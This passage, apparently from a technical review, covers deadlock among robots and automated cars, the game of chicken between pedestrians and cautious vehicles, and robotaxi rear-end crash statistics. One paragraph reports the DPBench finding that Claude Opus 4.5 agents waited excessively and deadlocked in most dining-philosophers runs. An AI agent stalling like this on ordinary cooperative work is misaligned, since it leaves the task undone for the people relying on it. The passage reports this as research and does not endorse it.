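(N + 1)(N − 1)! / 2

This comes to 4 for three robots, 15 for four (their simulations found 18) and almost two million for ten. The count doesn't show how often deadlock happens, because some patterns may be very unlikely. But it explains why Grover and colleagues did not try to write an escape manoeuvre for each pattern, and limited their remedy to two and three robots.

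### Escape manoeuvres and rules of the road

A small random push would end the head-on standstill, since that one is unstable. But Grover and colleagues reject pushes as a general remedy because the push itself may break the safety condition, and the filter that caused the deadlock takes control again afterward and may cause another.

Their alternative has three phases. The robots use the ordinary filter until they detect that they have stopped short of their goals. They then rotate around each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places. Finally, they drive to their goals, moving apart as they go. Grover and colleagues prove that the deadlock does not recur and demonstrated the method on real robots. The method needs space for the rotation, and all the robots must take part. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier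 Function* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objects that the method reacts only after the robots are stuck and that the proof covers no more than three robots.

A right-hand rule acts earlier. If both robots in the head-on case steer to their own right, they move to opposite sides of the line and pass. This takes little effort, but every robot must follow the same convention and have room on its right. Li and colleagues report that the size of the sideways push is hard to choose, and that a similar clockwise manoeuvre can make the controller switch back and forth infinitely many times in a finite period. They also accept an earlier finding that always passing on the same side does not suit every situation. Their method uses predefined rules to pick the escape direction that requires the least turning. None of these methods helps on the one-lane bridge, where the cars cannot pass each other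 and need an order of crossing.

Fixed priority gives each robot a rank, and when two robots conflict, the lower-ranked one gives way. This settles every such conflict immediately, but someone must assign the ranks beforehand, which is impractical among vehicles from different companies. A low-ranked robot may also wait a long time in steady traffic, and if a high-ranked robot breaks down just before a crossing, the others may wait for it indefinitely.

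The order can come from the situation instead of from assigned ranks. The filter in *LiveNet* (2024) projects both robots' paths forward and estimates when each robot will reach the point where the paths cross. The robot due first goes, and the other yields. This rule is least reliable when the robots are due at almost the same moment, because a small measurement error can then make each robot estimate that it is due second, and both yield.

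Communication removes that ambiguity, because a central controller can choose everyone's movements together. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, used such a controller as a benchmark in randomised simulations. Controllers that calculated only their own robot's movement made worse progress than those that calculated everyone's. In one version that calculated everyone's movements without communication, each robot estimated what the others would do and corrected its estimate by watching them. The group performed as well as under central control, so the benefit seems to come more from considering everyone's movements together than from exchanging messages. Good average performance in simulation does not guarantee that robots will avoid deadlock, however, and Grover and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Duhaut and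 colleagues that robots cannot rule it out without sharing some information about the whole group.

### Unequal responsibility for avoidance

The filters in the head-on case divide the work of avoidance equally. In a crowd, one robot may be hemmed in while its neighbour has plenty of room, and an equal split may then leave the hemmed-in robot with no permitted action.

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, recalculate the robots' shares of responsibility at every control step. Each robot has a feasibility margin, which is the amount by which its best available action satisfies its tightest condition. If the margin is negative, no action satisfies all of the robot's conditions. Their algorithm chooses the shares that maximize the group's lowest margin. In one example with eight robots and 25 interacting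 pairs, equal shares left three robots with no permitted action. The new shares raised the lowest margin from −0.211 to +0.001, just enough to give every robot a permitted action.

They then simulated groups of six to twelve robots crossing a square 5.2 m wide. The robots differed in power, could accelerate only along their heading, and had random starting points and goals.

| How robots share the work | Control steps with no permitted action | Runs with a safety violation |
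|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51.0% | 118 of 160 |
| In proportion to capability | 49.2% | 121 of 160 |
| Recalculated at each step | 6.2% | 24 of 160 |

A fully centralised filter had no permitted action in 5.6% of steps, so the recalculated shares recover nearly all of what decentralisation loses. But recalculating them requires a computer with access to every robot's state, which must broadcast the new shares at each step. The violations in the first two rows show that a filter's guarantee fails whenever it has no permitted action to pass on.

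Sah and Keshavan state that deadlock is outside the scope of their work, and splitting the permitted closing speed unequally does not prevent it in the head-on case. If the robots split that speed 90 to 10, one may approach nine times as fast as the other. But the total still falls to zero at 1 m, so both robots stop, though in a different place than with equal shares. Li and colleagues report a similar limit for a version of ORCA with variable responsibility, which still assigns robots zero speed in dense surroundings.

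### Controllers that rule out a standstill

Two papers from late 2026 present controllers designed so that the robots cannot remain at a standstill. Both assume that each robot follows a fixed path and changes only its speed.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) considers warehouse corridors that cross. A single barrier function covers all the robots and allows at most one of them in the conflict zone at the crossing. A central controller chooses every robot's acceleration. Like an ordinary filter, it stays close to the planned accelerations, but it also uses a yielding matrix, a table of numbers that expresses which robot should give way to which. Of two robots, the one with the larger number tends to go first, but the controller can override this preference, unlike a fixed priority.

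Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots can't all stay stopped if two conditions hold. Every planner must command its robot to accelerate from rest, and one robot must have a positive number against each of the others that is larger than theirs against it. When all the robots are stationary, braking can't shorten their stopping distances, so the safety condition doesn't affect their accelerations. The preferences then determine the accelerations, and they give the favoured robot a positive one. The result doesn't guarantee that every robot eventually gets through.

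In simulation, two robots started from rest, each 30 m from the crossing. Robot 1 crossed first when the numbers were set to 2 and 1, and robot 2 crossed first when they were swapped. When robot 1 had the preference but failed 10 m before the crossing and braked to a stop, robot 2 stopped yielding and went first. The method therefore avoids the main weakness of fixed priority. If robot 1 fails inside the conflict zone, robot 2 stops safely at the edge but remains stuck there.

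Rostomyan and colleagues' guarantees require extra distance between robots as well as central control. Because robots can brake only so hard, the controller must sometimes relax its safety condition slightly, and a larger margin compensates. The simulated robots had a radius of 1 m and the controller used a margin of 4 m, which would be hard to fit into a crowded building. The simulations involved only two robots, although the proof covers any number.

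Sinhmar and colleagues dispense with both the central controller and the preferences. Each robot carries an internal number z. It speeds up when z is positive and slows down when z is negative. Evidence that the robot will reach a crossing first pushes z up, evidence that it will arrive second pushes z down, and without evidence z decays to zero. A simplified version for two robots is

dz₁/dt = −ρz₁ + g(z₁ − z₂)

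with the same equation for robot 2 with the numbers swapped. Here ρ is the rate of decay, and g is larger when the conflict is more serious. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference z₁ − z₂ changes at (2g − ρ) times its own size. With ρ = 1 per second and a mild conflict (g = 0.3), any difference dies away and both robots keep their normal speed. In a serious conflict (g = 1), a difference of 1% becomes a hundred times larger in under five seconds. One robot has then sped up, the other has slowed down, and they have an order. Indecision is unstable by design, and a tiny accidental difference is enough to end it.

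In 250 simulated runs with 4 to 32 robots, every robot reached its goal and no two came closer than the safety distance. Sinhmar and colleagues compared the method with ORCA, two filters based on control barrier functions, and LivePoint, an earlier method that regulates speed to prevent deadlock. LivePoint came closest to matching it, but LivePoint's success rate fell as the groups grew. The simulated robots steered like cars and could not move sideways, which probably put ORCA at a disadvantage, as it may have in the HiCrowd simulations.

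The team also ran six real robots across a shared central area, with overhead motion capture supplying their positions. One robot passed first in one run and last in another, even though each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 cm between the two runs. This confirms that small chance differences decide the order, so nobody can predict it, which is a drawback if one robot is carrying something urgent.

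The guarantee excludes robots that meet head-on, because they cannot get past each other just by changing speed along a shared line. A separate planner has to find new paths for them. The guarantee also requires every agent to run the same controller, so it does not cover pedestrians or other companies' vehicles.

### Breaking a tie at random

Designers can also create the difference between agents deliberately, with random numbers. Suppose two cars wait at the bridge, and in each round each car sets off with probability p, independently of the other. At least one car moves with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p), and both move with probability p². The chance that the first move is a simultaneous one is therefore

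p² / p(2 − p) = p / (2 − p)

and the mean number of rounds until something moves is 1 / p(2 − p).

| Probability of moving, p | Chance that both move first | Mean rounds until the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50 |

The cars don't need to be ranked, exchange messages or predict each other's behavior. But reducing the risk of conflict lengthens the wait, and when p is small, halving the risk roughly doubles the wait.

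The best value of p, the probability that each car moves in a given round, depends on whether the cars can stop after setting off. If they can notice at once, back off and try again, a simultaneous start only delays them. The mean number of rounds until exactly one car moves is 1 / [2p(1 − p)], which is lowest, at two, when p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is 5.6, so the extra caution only adds delay. If the cars cannot stop, a lower p is worth the longer wait because it makes a collision less likely.

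The probability p that each agent moves in a given round has to be lower when there are more agents. Ten robots that each move with probability 0.5 need about 102 rounds on average before exactly one of them moves, because several usually start together. At p = 0.1, they need about 2.6 rounds. Random tie-breaking therefore works best if the agents know roughly how many others are waiting.

Software agents can also deadlock by waiting. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. When the philosophers took turns to act, those controlled by Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 12 of 20 runs. The paper attributes this to the model waiting far more than other models did, which led to standoffs that lasted until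 time ran out.

With 20 runs, the true rate could be from 39% to 78%, and the model is no longer current. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, deadlocked in 10% of runs under different rules in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), by the same two researchers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked when taking turns in the original test, and neither did philosophers who chose among the legal actions at random. A philosopher who acts at random will eventually pick up a free fork, but if all five keep waiting, the forks stay where they are.

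## When others learn that an agent always gives way

Two agents that both yield can deadlock. If only one always yields, the other can go first every time. A car that stops for anyone who steps into the road may lose a lot of time, because people who know it will stop have little reason to wait for it.

### The game of chicken

Game theorists call this kind of encounter a game of chicken, after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each player wants the other to yield, but both do worst if neither does. At a street crossing, the players are a pedestrian and an approaching car. Suppose that whichever of them waits loses 1 point, and that each loses 1,000 points in a collision.

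| | Car drives on | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | Both lose 1,000 | Car loses 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian loses 1 | Both lose 1 |

Let q be the probability that the car drives on when someone steps out. The pedestrian's expected loss is 1,000q from stepping out and 1 from waiting, so stepping out is better if the car drives on in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. Pedestrians will therefore always step out in front of a car known always to yield, and the car will have to wait. There is also an equilibrium in which the car goes and the pedestrian waits, but a policy of always yielding rules it out.

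If a car drove on slightly more often than once in 1,000 encounters, waiting would become the better choice, but the car would be threatening people's lives. A harmless penalty worth 5, such as sounding the horn or approaching closely but safely, could replace the collision. If the car penalised a fraction q of the people who step out, the expected penalty would be 5q, so it would have to penalise more than one in five of them to make waiting the better choice.

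The required frequency is how much the pedestrian dislikes waiting divided by how much they dislike the penalty. A penalty they dislike less than waiting won't deter them, even if the car applies it every time. For example, if a pedestrian is about to miss a train and rates waiting as 10 and a horn as 5 on the same scale of dislike, the horn makes no difference.

### Millard-Ball's argument

Adam Millard-Ball, a transport planner and economist, applied the game to whole cities in the article *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarises the argument. On most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and any driver might be drunk or distracted. Pedestrians who know that an automated car is never impaired and obeys the law can cross "with impunity",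 and may only need to step into the street to make the car slow down.

Millard-Ball expects this to put automated cars at a disadvantage in dense city centres, where people may switch to walking and cycling. Cities could respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or by giving more streets to pedestrians. Automated cars might also exploit one another, each cutting in because the other will brake. He told the mapping company HERE in an interview that the technology was too young to show what will happen in ten or twenty years, and that the model explores possible outcomes.

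The impunity has a physical limit, which Millard-Ball acknowledges. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, give the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

d = vt + v² / 2μg

where v is its speed, t its reaction time, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and friction of 0.7, a car needs 21 m at 50 km/h and 9 m at 30 km/h. It will hit anyone who steps out closer than that and stays in its path, however cautious its policy.

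Millard-Ball also exaggerates how much pedestrians yield today. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites studies in which 60 to 65% of pedestrians at unmarked crossing points did not wait for human-driven vehicles to pass. In a station car park in Leeds, pedestrians got priority in 65% of their encounters with such vehicles. People already rely on human drivers to brake, and traffic still moves, though automated cars may make this reliance more common.

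### Sequential chicken

In a real encounter, both sides adjust their speed several times as they approach. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, model this as a series of games called sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach a crossing point, each along a line of squares. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot swerve or stop completely, and they can communicate only through their speed. The model penalizes each of them slightly for lost time and heavily for a collision. The solution works backwards from the crossing point, because the value of each position depends on the positions that can follow it.

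A cut-down version shows the logic. Suppose slowing costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. If exactly one side slows, the other passes first and the conflict is over. If both slow or neither does, they come one turn closer and choose again. Let V be the average loss each side faces if the conflict continues to the next turn, and p the probability that the other side slows now. Pressing on costs (1 − p)V on average, and slowing costs 1 + pV. When both sides mix the two actions in equilibrium, these costs must be equal, which gives

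p = ½ (1 − 1/V)

V is 1,000 on the last turn and smaller further away, so both sides become more likely to slow as they get closer.

| Turns left before a collision | Probability that each side slows |
|---|---|
| 15 | 3% |
| 12 | 16% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 1 | just under 50% |

The probability of slowing never reaches 100%, because if one side were certain to slow, the other would always press on. Fox and colleagues find that when position is the only signal, optimal play by both sides must include some chance of a collision. In the simplified version, about one encounter in 2,700 ends in a collision if it starts 15 turns away. A car that had 50 such encounters a day would hit someone about every eight weeks. If a collision is as bad as a million delays, the rate falls to about one in 33,000. Making a collision even worse would hardly lower the rate further, because each turn has at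 least a 50% chance that both sides make the same choice and the conflict continues.

Camara and Fox present the model as a solution to the freezing robot problem, since a car that sometimes presses on will make some pedestrians yield. In a single encounter, however, the car gains nothing on average. Starting 15 turns away in the cut-down version, each side loses 1.03 on average, while a car that gave way would lose 1. The car saves time when the pedestrian slows, but it loses that gain on turns when both slow and in rare collisions. The car benefits when pedestrians keep arriving, because a car that always yields may never get through, whereas one that goes first half the time gets through after two encounters on average.

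A car could do better if people knew in advance that it would not give way, because they would then wait and it would rarely have to carry out the threat. If the car is bluffing, this works only until somebody tests it. In the driving-simulator experiment in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023), an automated car at a T-junction sometimes decides not to stop, but it makes an emergency stop if the human driver does not stop either, so a driver who noticed this could go first every time.

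### What a collision costs in experiments

The model's predictions depend on how people weigh a collision against lost time. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) reports that when researchers tracked pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, the model fit best when a collision counted as about as bad as three seconds of delay. In virtual reality, with a simulated car, people accepted almost any delay to avoid a collision. The paper attributes the low laboratory figure to participants treating the task as a competition in a setting where they couldn't get hurt.

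*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test with a real automated vehicle. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a one-person vehicle that played sequential chicken. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 m/s and a person on board could cut the power. Participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them in proportion to the vehicle.

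The pedestrian went first in 57% of the 572 recorded conflicts, and the vehicle in the other 43%. Participants became more likely to slow as they got closer, much as the model predicts. But in the best fit, a collision was again only as bad as losing three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds in real traffic. The experimenters had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the person on board.

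Soni and Fox suggest that the three seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. If so, discomfort is a weak threat, since a penalty worth three seconds of waiting cannot make anyone wait longer. The experiment also did not include a vehicle that always yields, so it does not show how much more people would have taken advantage of one.

### Do people know that the car will stop?

Millard-Ball's argument holds only if pedestrians are very sure that the car will yield. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, they need to know that the car fails to yield less than once in 1,000 crossings. They would need about 3,000 crossings without a failure to be 95% confident of that. If a collision is a million times as bad, they would need about three million. Nobody can gain that confidence from personal experience, so pedestrians would have to rely on the cars' reputation.

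Pedestrians also have to recognise an automated car. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball accepts that people may be unable to tell which cars are automated during a slow rollout, and may wait until they are sure a car has seen them. This is less of a problem with robotaxis, whose roof sensors make them easy to spot.

A low-speed collision usually costs a driver only a repair bill, so drivers need much less confidence than pedestrians that a cautious car will yield before they push in front of it. If people respond to incentives as the game assumes, drivers should take advantage of cautious cars sooner than pedestrians do.

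### How drivers treat automated cars

The evidence on drivers is mixed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car and followed it more closely. The experimenters concluded that the drivers were exploiting the car's defensive policy.

*In the driver's mind* (2024) points out that the experimenters had told those drivers how the automated car would behave. Drivers in a second experiment were also told, and they too accepted shorter gaps. Three studies that told participants nothing about the car's behaviour found no significant difference. This supports the logic of the game, in which people exploit a policy they know. It does not show that ordinary drivers already do so, but they may start as the cars become familiar.

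Personality seems to matter too. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites a study in which only moderate and aggressive drivers became more aggressive around automated cars, and aggressive drivers were the most likely to exploit them. It also cites a dissenting view that drivers react to how much they trust the technology, not to how the car drives.

Several studies have found that people follow automated cars more closely than other cars. They may be exploiting the automated cars' caution, but they may also follow closely because those cars drive smoothly and predictably. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* cites evidence that people behind automated cars also drive more erratically, but *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* cites evidence that they drive more steadily and with more time to spare before a collision.

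In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver says in a video that she goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis at stop signs when it is their turn, because she knows they will stop. Her reasoning matches Millard-Ball's almost exactly, but one video cannot show how common this is. Other Austin residents quoted in the article said that the cars had become more aggressive. In Rochester, Minnesota, stories of drivers tailgating a slow automated shuttle and aggressively overtaking it at crosswalks led the state's Department of Transportation to publish a study of the problem. The drivers may overtake out of impatience, not because they expect the shuttle to give way, but they endanger any pedestrian it has stopped for.

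### How pedestrians treat automated vehicles

Hulse found little sign that pedestrians exploit automated vehicles. In a survey of 267 people, respondents did not consider pedestrians less vulnerable around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. Hulse also observed 330 people, including joggers and cyclists, around real automated shuttle pods in a shared space in London. Some started to cross boldly but then became more hesitant, and most of those meeting a pod head-on or from behind gave way to it. Hulse concluded that the people around the pods were not taking undue risks and seemed uncertain and uncomfortable.

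However, the pods were unfamiliar, and people may grow bolder as they get used to them. Hulse limits the reassuring conclusion about safety to the short term. The study also compared the pods with published findings about other vehicles rather than with human-driven vehicles on the same site.

Hulse describes an earlier virtual-reality experiment in the Netherlands that also found no effect. Gap size and vehicle speed predicted whether people crossed, but whether the vehicle was automated did not. Experiments of this kind can accidentally teach participants to exploit the car. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) found that the car slowed down in every trial in five studies (16%), and warns that participants might come to expect it always to stop. Participants who cross boldly in such a study may be responding sensibly to the experiment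 rather than showing a general attitude to automated cars.

In real traffic, researchers sometimes hide the driver so that an ordinary car appears automated. *Predictors of cyclists’ and pedestrians’ behavior in interactions with turning automated vehicles* (2025) used this method and found that apparent automation affected how long people took to cross and how they moved their heads. The vehicle's movements had a particularly strong influence. If people mainly react to how a vehicle moves, a car that brakes early and hesitates may encourage them to go first whether or not they know a computer is driving.

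### Law and cameras

The game leaves out social norms and the law, both of which discourage people from blocking traffic. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales noted in a 2018 consultation that obstructing free passage along a highway is already a crime. Some organisations that responded wanted a specific offence of impeding automated vehicles, and pointed out that the vehicles' sensors could supply the evidence. Others objected that such a law could stop people from crossing where they wish. On rural roads without pavements, people often have to walk on the carriageway.

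Cameras probably deter drivers more than they deter pedestrians, because cars have number plates. Identifying pedestrians would take something like the face recognition that Shenzhen, China, has reportedly tested for fining jaywalkers. Many people would consider that too great a loss of privacy just to keep cars moving.

### Is deliberate discomfort acceptable?

The 2018 consultation also asked whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, which might injure someone who does not move. According to the Scottish Law Commission, about 60 of the 125 respondents who engaged with the question were strongly against this, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions.

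Charles Fox, one of the creators of sequential chicken, argued that a vehicle known to be completely safe would make no progress, so it must be able to pose a credible threat, though it would carry out the threat extremely rarely. Wayve, which develops self-driving software, expected edging through to be necessary in most urban centres. Another developer, FiveAI, thought that pedestrians who fail to move away from a vehicle should expect some possibility of injury, as they do with human drivers.

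Opponents thought the practice would put vehicles above people. DeafblindUK would accept it only if sensors could stop the vehicle before it touched anyone who was deaf, blind or unable to move away. The consultation gave the example of a group surrounding a casualty in the road. A human driver would see why they were not moving, but an automated vehicle might not.

Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions an "undesirable and unethical" solution. They propose instead making assertive pedestrians uncomfortable by entering their personal space, which extends to about 1.2 m. Other suggestions include horns and jets of water. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* acknowledges that engineers have almost no precedent for deliberately harming members of the public, even slightly and for the benefit of others. It compares the idea with Facebook's widely criticised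 experiment of showing users sad news without their consent.

A close approach is safe only at very low speed. By the stopping-distance formula above, with the same reaction time and friction, a car 1.2 m from a pedestrian can stop in time only if it is moving at no more than about 1.9 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Even then, the approach makes everyone in the way uncomfortable, including people who cannot move. The Freight Transport Association accepted edging only where pedestrians were already moving and so could get past the vehicle.

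A determined pedestrian can hold up a self-driving car that creeps forward and stops for anyone who stays put. The policy still seems defensible, since careful human drivers do the same and nobody gets hurt. A penalty strong enough to move that pedestrian would also fall on someone who is blind, injured or helping a casualty, unless the car could reliably tell them apart. The infrastructure company Amey suggested an audible warning that the vehicle needs to move, which would punish nobody and would help with pedestrians who are willing to wait but have not realised that the car is trying to move.

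## Crashes linked to sudden braking and hesitation

When a car brakes for a pedestrian, the driver behind may hit the car. This is the most common form of induced risk, the danger a car creates by stopping, braking or waiting. Braking is nearly always worth that risk if the pedestrian is real, but not if the car has mistaken a plastic bag for one.

### Braking with another car close behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h). The driver behind keeps a headway of one second, which at this speed is a gap of 13 m. The leading car brakes without warning, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, travelling 19.5 m before starting to brake. The follower can avoid a collision only if

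gap + v² / 2a₁ ≥ vt + v² / 2a₂

where v is the starting speed, t the follower's reaction time, and a₁ and a₂ the decelerations of the leader and the follower. The left side is the room available, which includes the leader's own stopping distance. The right side is the distance the follower needs. If the follower brakes hard, at 6 m/s², that distance is 33.6 m.

| Leader's deceleration | Leader's stopping distance | What happens to the follower |
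|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 42 m | Stops with 22 m to spare |
| 4 m/s² | 21 m | Stops with 0.5 m to spare |
| 6 m/s² | 14 m | Hits the leader at 32 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 11 m | Hits the leader at 39 km/h |

Braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² shortens the leader's stopping distance by 7 m, which is enough to avoid hitting a child standing 18 m ahead. If nothing is there, the harder braking turns a near miss with the car behind into a collision at 32 km/h.

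The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how unexpected the braking is as well as how hard it is. At a red light, the driver behind expects to stop. If that driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, they stop about 4 m short of the car ahead, even when it brakes at 6 m/s². A longer headway would also prevent the collision, because when both cars brake equally hard, the follower is safe if the headway is at least as long as the reaction time. Drivers tend to follow automated cars closely, which leaves them less time to react to unexpected braking.

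The lead car may also avoid being hit. The driver behind it might stop in time but be hit by a third car, or might swerve into a cyclist.

### Why the share of rear-end crashes misleads

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision that causes an injury or any damage. In 73% of the reported crashes in autonomous mode, another vehicle struck the automated vehicle from behind, according to Goodall's *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (2021). In a poster on the same work, Goodall notes that rear-end collisions make up 33% of all US crashes. Goodall also notes there that the rate at which other vehicles struck automated ones from behind had apparently not changed since reporting began in 2015, although developers had kept improving their software.

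When a car rarely causes crashes, the crashes that other drivers cause make up a larger share of its total. The gap between 73% and 33% therefore does not show that automated cars attract rear-end crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives an example. Among crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police, another car ran into the back of a Waymo robotaxi in 20% (13 of 64), compared with 11% for human drivers. Yet per mile driven, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars with human drivers.

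California's low reporting threshold distorts the comparison further. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has also collected crash reports from operators of automated vehicles, initially with a similarly low threshold. Teoh and colleagues reviewed the reports through 2024 and judged that 78% of the 736 crashes they included were too minor for a reasonable person to call the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the property-damage threshold, so raw counts before and after that date are not comparable either.

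Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched crashes by the conditions in which they happened, to make the comparison fairer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Crashes of automated vehicles were less likely in most matched scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. These results are consistent with automated cars having trouble in poor light and at junctions. They do not show whether braking or hesitation was the cause, and the automated group includes cars with a human driver in charge.

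### How often other drivers hit robotaxis from behind

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and Waymo is the only US robotaxi operator that has published enough. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. They counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would or might have reported, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They used police records to count crashes by human drivers.

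| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit by the car behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The first two rows cover crashes between two vehicles. The human rate is the same in both, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Waymo's cars almost never ran into the car ahead. The reduction in hits from behind could be due to chance, since the interval just includes 1, but a large increase is unlikely. If sudden braking were a major hazard, the ratio for hits from behind should be well above 1.

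A weakness of the comparison is that the two groups drove on different streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Rear-end crashes do less damage on slow streets, so fewer of them are serious enough to count.

Waymo publishes newer figures on its safety page, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It is also adjusted upward to account for injury crashes not reported to police.

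On these figures, Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, while human drivers would have been in 169 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was 0.32 per million miles, 48% lower than the human rate of 0.62. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 88, the reduction is between about 36% and 58% if the human benchmark is exactly right.

This reduction is weaker evidence about braking than it seems, because the figures combine hitting the car ahead with being hit from behind. In about half of the benchmark's 169 crashes, or about 85, the human driver being counted would have been in front. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide as the two-vehicle crashes did in the Insurance Institute's study, with 13 hits from behind for every 2 into the car ahead, then other drivers hit its cars from behind in about 76 of them, only 10% below the human figure. For crashes in which an airbag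 deployed, which need no adjustment for under-reporting, the same method gives about 29 hits from behind each for Waymo and the human benchmark.

Other drivers seem to rear-end Waymo's cars about as often as they rear-end other cars, or somewhat less often. Nearly all of the clear improvement in rear-end crashes comes from Waymo's cars hitting the vehicle ahead less often. Sudden braking may still cause some of the hits from behind, if better anticipation prevents a similar number.

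### Was the braking necessary?

A driver might run into a car that is waiting at a red light, one that has braked for a pedestrian, or one that has braked for a plastic bag. Only the last is false-alarm braking, meaning braking for a hazard that does not exist or does not matter. Crash statistics generally group all three together. If a car yields to a pedestrian and the next car runs into it, Teoh and colleagues' rules classify the crash simply as front-to-rear. Jang used a language model to classify operators' reports and instructed it to code a car hit at a traffic light as "struck" even if the operator blamed the car for stopping abruptly. These rules make sense in studies of who hit whom, but they discard the detail needed to study unnecessary braking.

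Jang's study can cover every US operator because it compares types of crash rather than crash rates. Among rear-end crashes that involved at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The method uses the number of times cars are hit from behind as a measure of how much they drive. Jang points out that abrupt braking would increase that number, making driverless cars look less prone to hitting others than they are.

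Jang looked for such a bias by checking whether the cars were stationary when they crashed. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones, and Jang concludes that the data do not show the bias. This is weak reassurance, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, and will be if the gap is short enough. A low share of stationary cars is therefore compatible with frequent abrupt braking.

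The same measurement hints more strongly at hesitation in other kinds of crash. When two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. When one vehicle turned into the path of another, the figures were 42% and 5%. A driverless car might have stopped halfway through a turn and left others to steer around it, but it might equally have stopped to let a passenger out, or because it detected the other vehicle coming and had nowhere to go. These percentages are also based on few crashes, since the comparison includes only 576 driverless crashes of all types and severities.

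Driverless vehicles have few junction crashes, which suggests that hesitation at junctions does not cause many collisions. Waymo's figures include 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. Jang finds that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Waiting for a clear gap before turning left probably prevents far more crashes than it causes.

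Teoh and colleagues come closest to counting harmful stops, because they also judged which vehicle was the main contributor to each crash. They considered 53 front-to-rear crashes serious enough to report, across all operators and including cars with a safety driver. The automated vehicle ran into the other vehicle in three of them (about 6%), but was likely the main contributor in seven (13%). The researchers therefore thought an automated vehicle was probably to blame in at least four crashes where it hadn't run into anyone. Possible reasons include unnecessary braking and cutting in front of someone.

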